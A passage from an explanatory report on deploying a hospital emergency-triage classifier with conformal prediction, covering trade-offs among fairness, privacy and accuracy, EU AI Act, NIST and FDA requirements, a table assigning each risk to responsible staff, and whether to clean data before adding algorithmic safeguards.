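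A strict ranking would let a trivial gain in the first aim justify any loss in the second. Cresswell softens this in the fourth step by accepting that a small harm to one aim may be worth a large benefit to another. A hospital could also set a minimum for each aim and use the ranking only above those minimums.

Cresswell answers three objections. The first is that safeguards often reduce accuracy, and an inaccurate model is useless however fair or private it is. Cresswell replies that a model has no practical use until someone deploys it, and deployment requires compliance with laws on discrimination and data protection. This reply is strongest where regulators enforce such laws.

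Another objection is that some aims unavoidably conflict, such as measuring fairness and keeping group membership private. Cresswell agrees, and wants researchers to prove which aims are irreconcilable so that practitioners know when they have to choose. A further objection is that pursuing so many aims at once is unrealistic. Cresswell answers that practitioners only need to set priorities, assess the risks and watch for unexpected effects. This still takes work, since fully checking five aims across six patient groups means up to 30 measurements after each change, and the measurements for small groups will be unreliable.

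### What official rules ask for

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage classifier can belong to both classes, so its developer needs legal advice on which date applies.

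The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in writing the technical standards developers would use to show compliance and in setting up national authorities. It also lets the European Commission limit some AI Act duties for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection. The final requirements for medical AI are therefore still uncertain.

Article 10 of the Act requires developers to document where their data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how they labelled and cleaned the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases and gaps, and take steps to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The duty to state assumptions is particularly relevant to proxies, because a developer who had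 to write "we assume that health cost measures health need" might well have questioned that assumption.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The instructions for use must state each system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, and security measures must address poisoned data, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. A developer could declare coverage alongside other measures, but neither article requires uncertainty estimates or includes special provisions for distribution-free guarantees.

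The 2026 amendment also affects calibration by group. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity. An exception for detecting and correcting bias used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. The exception applies only where strictly necessary and requires safeguards, including deleting the data once the bias is corrected. These conditions suit a one-off check better than Mondrian calibration by ethnicity, which needs each new patient's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. It is unclear whether the exception would cover this continuing use.

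In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibility and set policies.
- **Map:** describe the purpose of a system, its setting and the people it affects.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide whether to proceed, treat the most important risks and respond to incidents.

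NIST recommends reporting the uncertainty of performance test results, but it doesn't require an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. It also lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, just as the hospital chooses $\alpha$ in conformal prediction.

The FDA's draft covers uncertainty in the most detail. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe the uncertainty in the labels they test against and explain any calibration of the model's output. It also considers the uncertainty of a device's outputs important because it helps reviewers interpret them. It suggests repeatability studies, which check whether a device gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. A conformal method that adds random noise to each case could do badly in such a study even with perfect coverage.

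These kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. If the classifier includes "immediate" in the prediction set for 180 of 200 patients who needed it, a confidence interval around the 90% shows that chance could have moved the result by about four percentage points either way. The interval describes how precisely the manufacturer knows the average, whereas a prediction set is an output for one patient. Under the draft, manufacturers should report the interval and could add the set as additional information.

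The draft is not binding and was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Two industry associations want changes because, they say, the draft was written with complex devices in mind and takes a one-size-fits-all approach (RAPS, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*).

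Some medical software does not count as a device. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the revision as part of a deregulatory push and notes that the new version drops a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

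Triage software is probably still a regulated device. To be exempt, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA doubts clinicians can do this when a decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but deciding whether a patient needs immediate care probably qualifies.

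Generative AI may eventually get different rules. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the idea of a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

None of these rules requires a conformal guarantee or accepts one in place of testing. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* predicts that the method will help developers show regulators that their uncertainty estimates are reliable. That seems realistic as long as developers also explain which patients and labels the guarantee covers.

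### The triage classifier, risk by risk

The table applies this process to the triage classifier. It shows one reasonable way to divide responsibility when a hospital buys the classifier from a manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own also takes on the manufacturer's work.

| Risk | Evidence that would address it | Who is responsible | What a conformal guarantee adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients differ from the calibration patients | Datasheet, tests at other sites, drift tests | Manufacturer before release, hospital data team afterwards | Coverage for local patients after local calibration |
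| Staff recorded the wrong urgency level | Specialists' review of a random sample | Head of emergency nursing | Coverage of the specialists' answers, if the hospital calibrates on them |
| The recorded level is a poor guide to need | Comparison with later events, such as admission to intensive care | Senior emergency doctor | Nothing until someone records a better outcome |
| Predictions are too low for one group | Comparison of predicted and reviewed levels by group | Manufacturer and senior emergency doctor | Little, because sets can cover biased records perfectly |
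| Coverage is lower for one group | Coverage and set size by group | Hospital data team | Equal coverage targets for groups named in advance |
| Patients lose privacy | Legal basis for using the records, attack tests, differential privacy | Data protection officer | Nothing |
| Someone tampers with data or files | Access logs, signed files, coverage on a fresh sample | Security team | Resistance to a limited number of changes, in special versions |
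| Nurses trust the sets too much or too little | Trial with and without the sets, record of overruled sets | Head of emergency nursing | A signal of difficulty, though single-level sets may be wrong more often than 10% of the time |
| The classifier shortens average waits but harms urgent patients | Tests on held-out requirements, outcomes of urgent patients | Medical director | Control of whatever loss the director chooses |
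| The hospital should not use the classifier at all | Comparison with current triage, consultation with patients | Hospital board | An error rate for the board to consider |

Most of the people in the third column do not work on the model. If a hospital leaves the whole table to its data team, the team is most likely to neglect the rows where the guarantee adds nothing, because the team has no measurements for them.

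### Fixing the data or adding safeguards

For practitioners with limited time, Bellotti and Zhao's essay makes a case for starting with the data, where many of the risks begin. Collecting more records from an under-represented group could improve the predictions themselves, whereas an algorithm that corrects coverage for that group usually makes the prediction sets larger.

The case for algorithmic safeguards is that data can never be fully cleaned. The FDA says bias may be difficult to eliminate completely, and the AI Act requires data to be error-free only as far as possible. Even a clean dataset goes out of date when the patient population changes, and it doesn't stop an attacker from altering new inputs. A hospital that waits for clean data may also keep using an older triage system that makes more mistakes.

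Errors in the training data mostly make the prediction sets larger, whereas errors in the calibration data can make the guarantee misleading. Correcting the calibration data also takes much less time. If a specialist needs five minutes per patient, reviewing 1,000 calibration patients takes about 83 hours, and reviewing 100,000 training patients takes more than 8,000 hours.

A sensible first step is therefore to take a random sample of recent patients, label it as accurately as the hospital can afford, and use one part for calibration and another for testing. The results then show where the training data need work. If prediction sets for ambulance patients are much larger than those for other patients, the hospital can collect more ambulance records or correct their labels before working on the rest of the data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that practitioners who use conformal methods often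 neglect to check the model itself.

This order has limits. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about one patient with a condition that affects one in a thousand, so rare diseases need a separate search. The sample also leaves out people who never reached the hospital. And the hospital has to establish its right to use the records before this work begins, because cleaner labels or a better algorithm cannot give it that right later.
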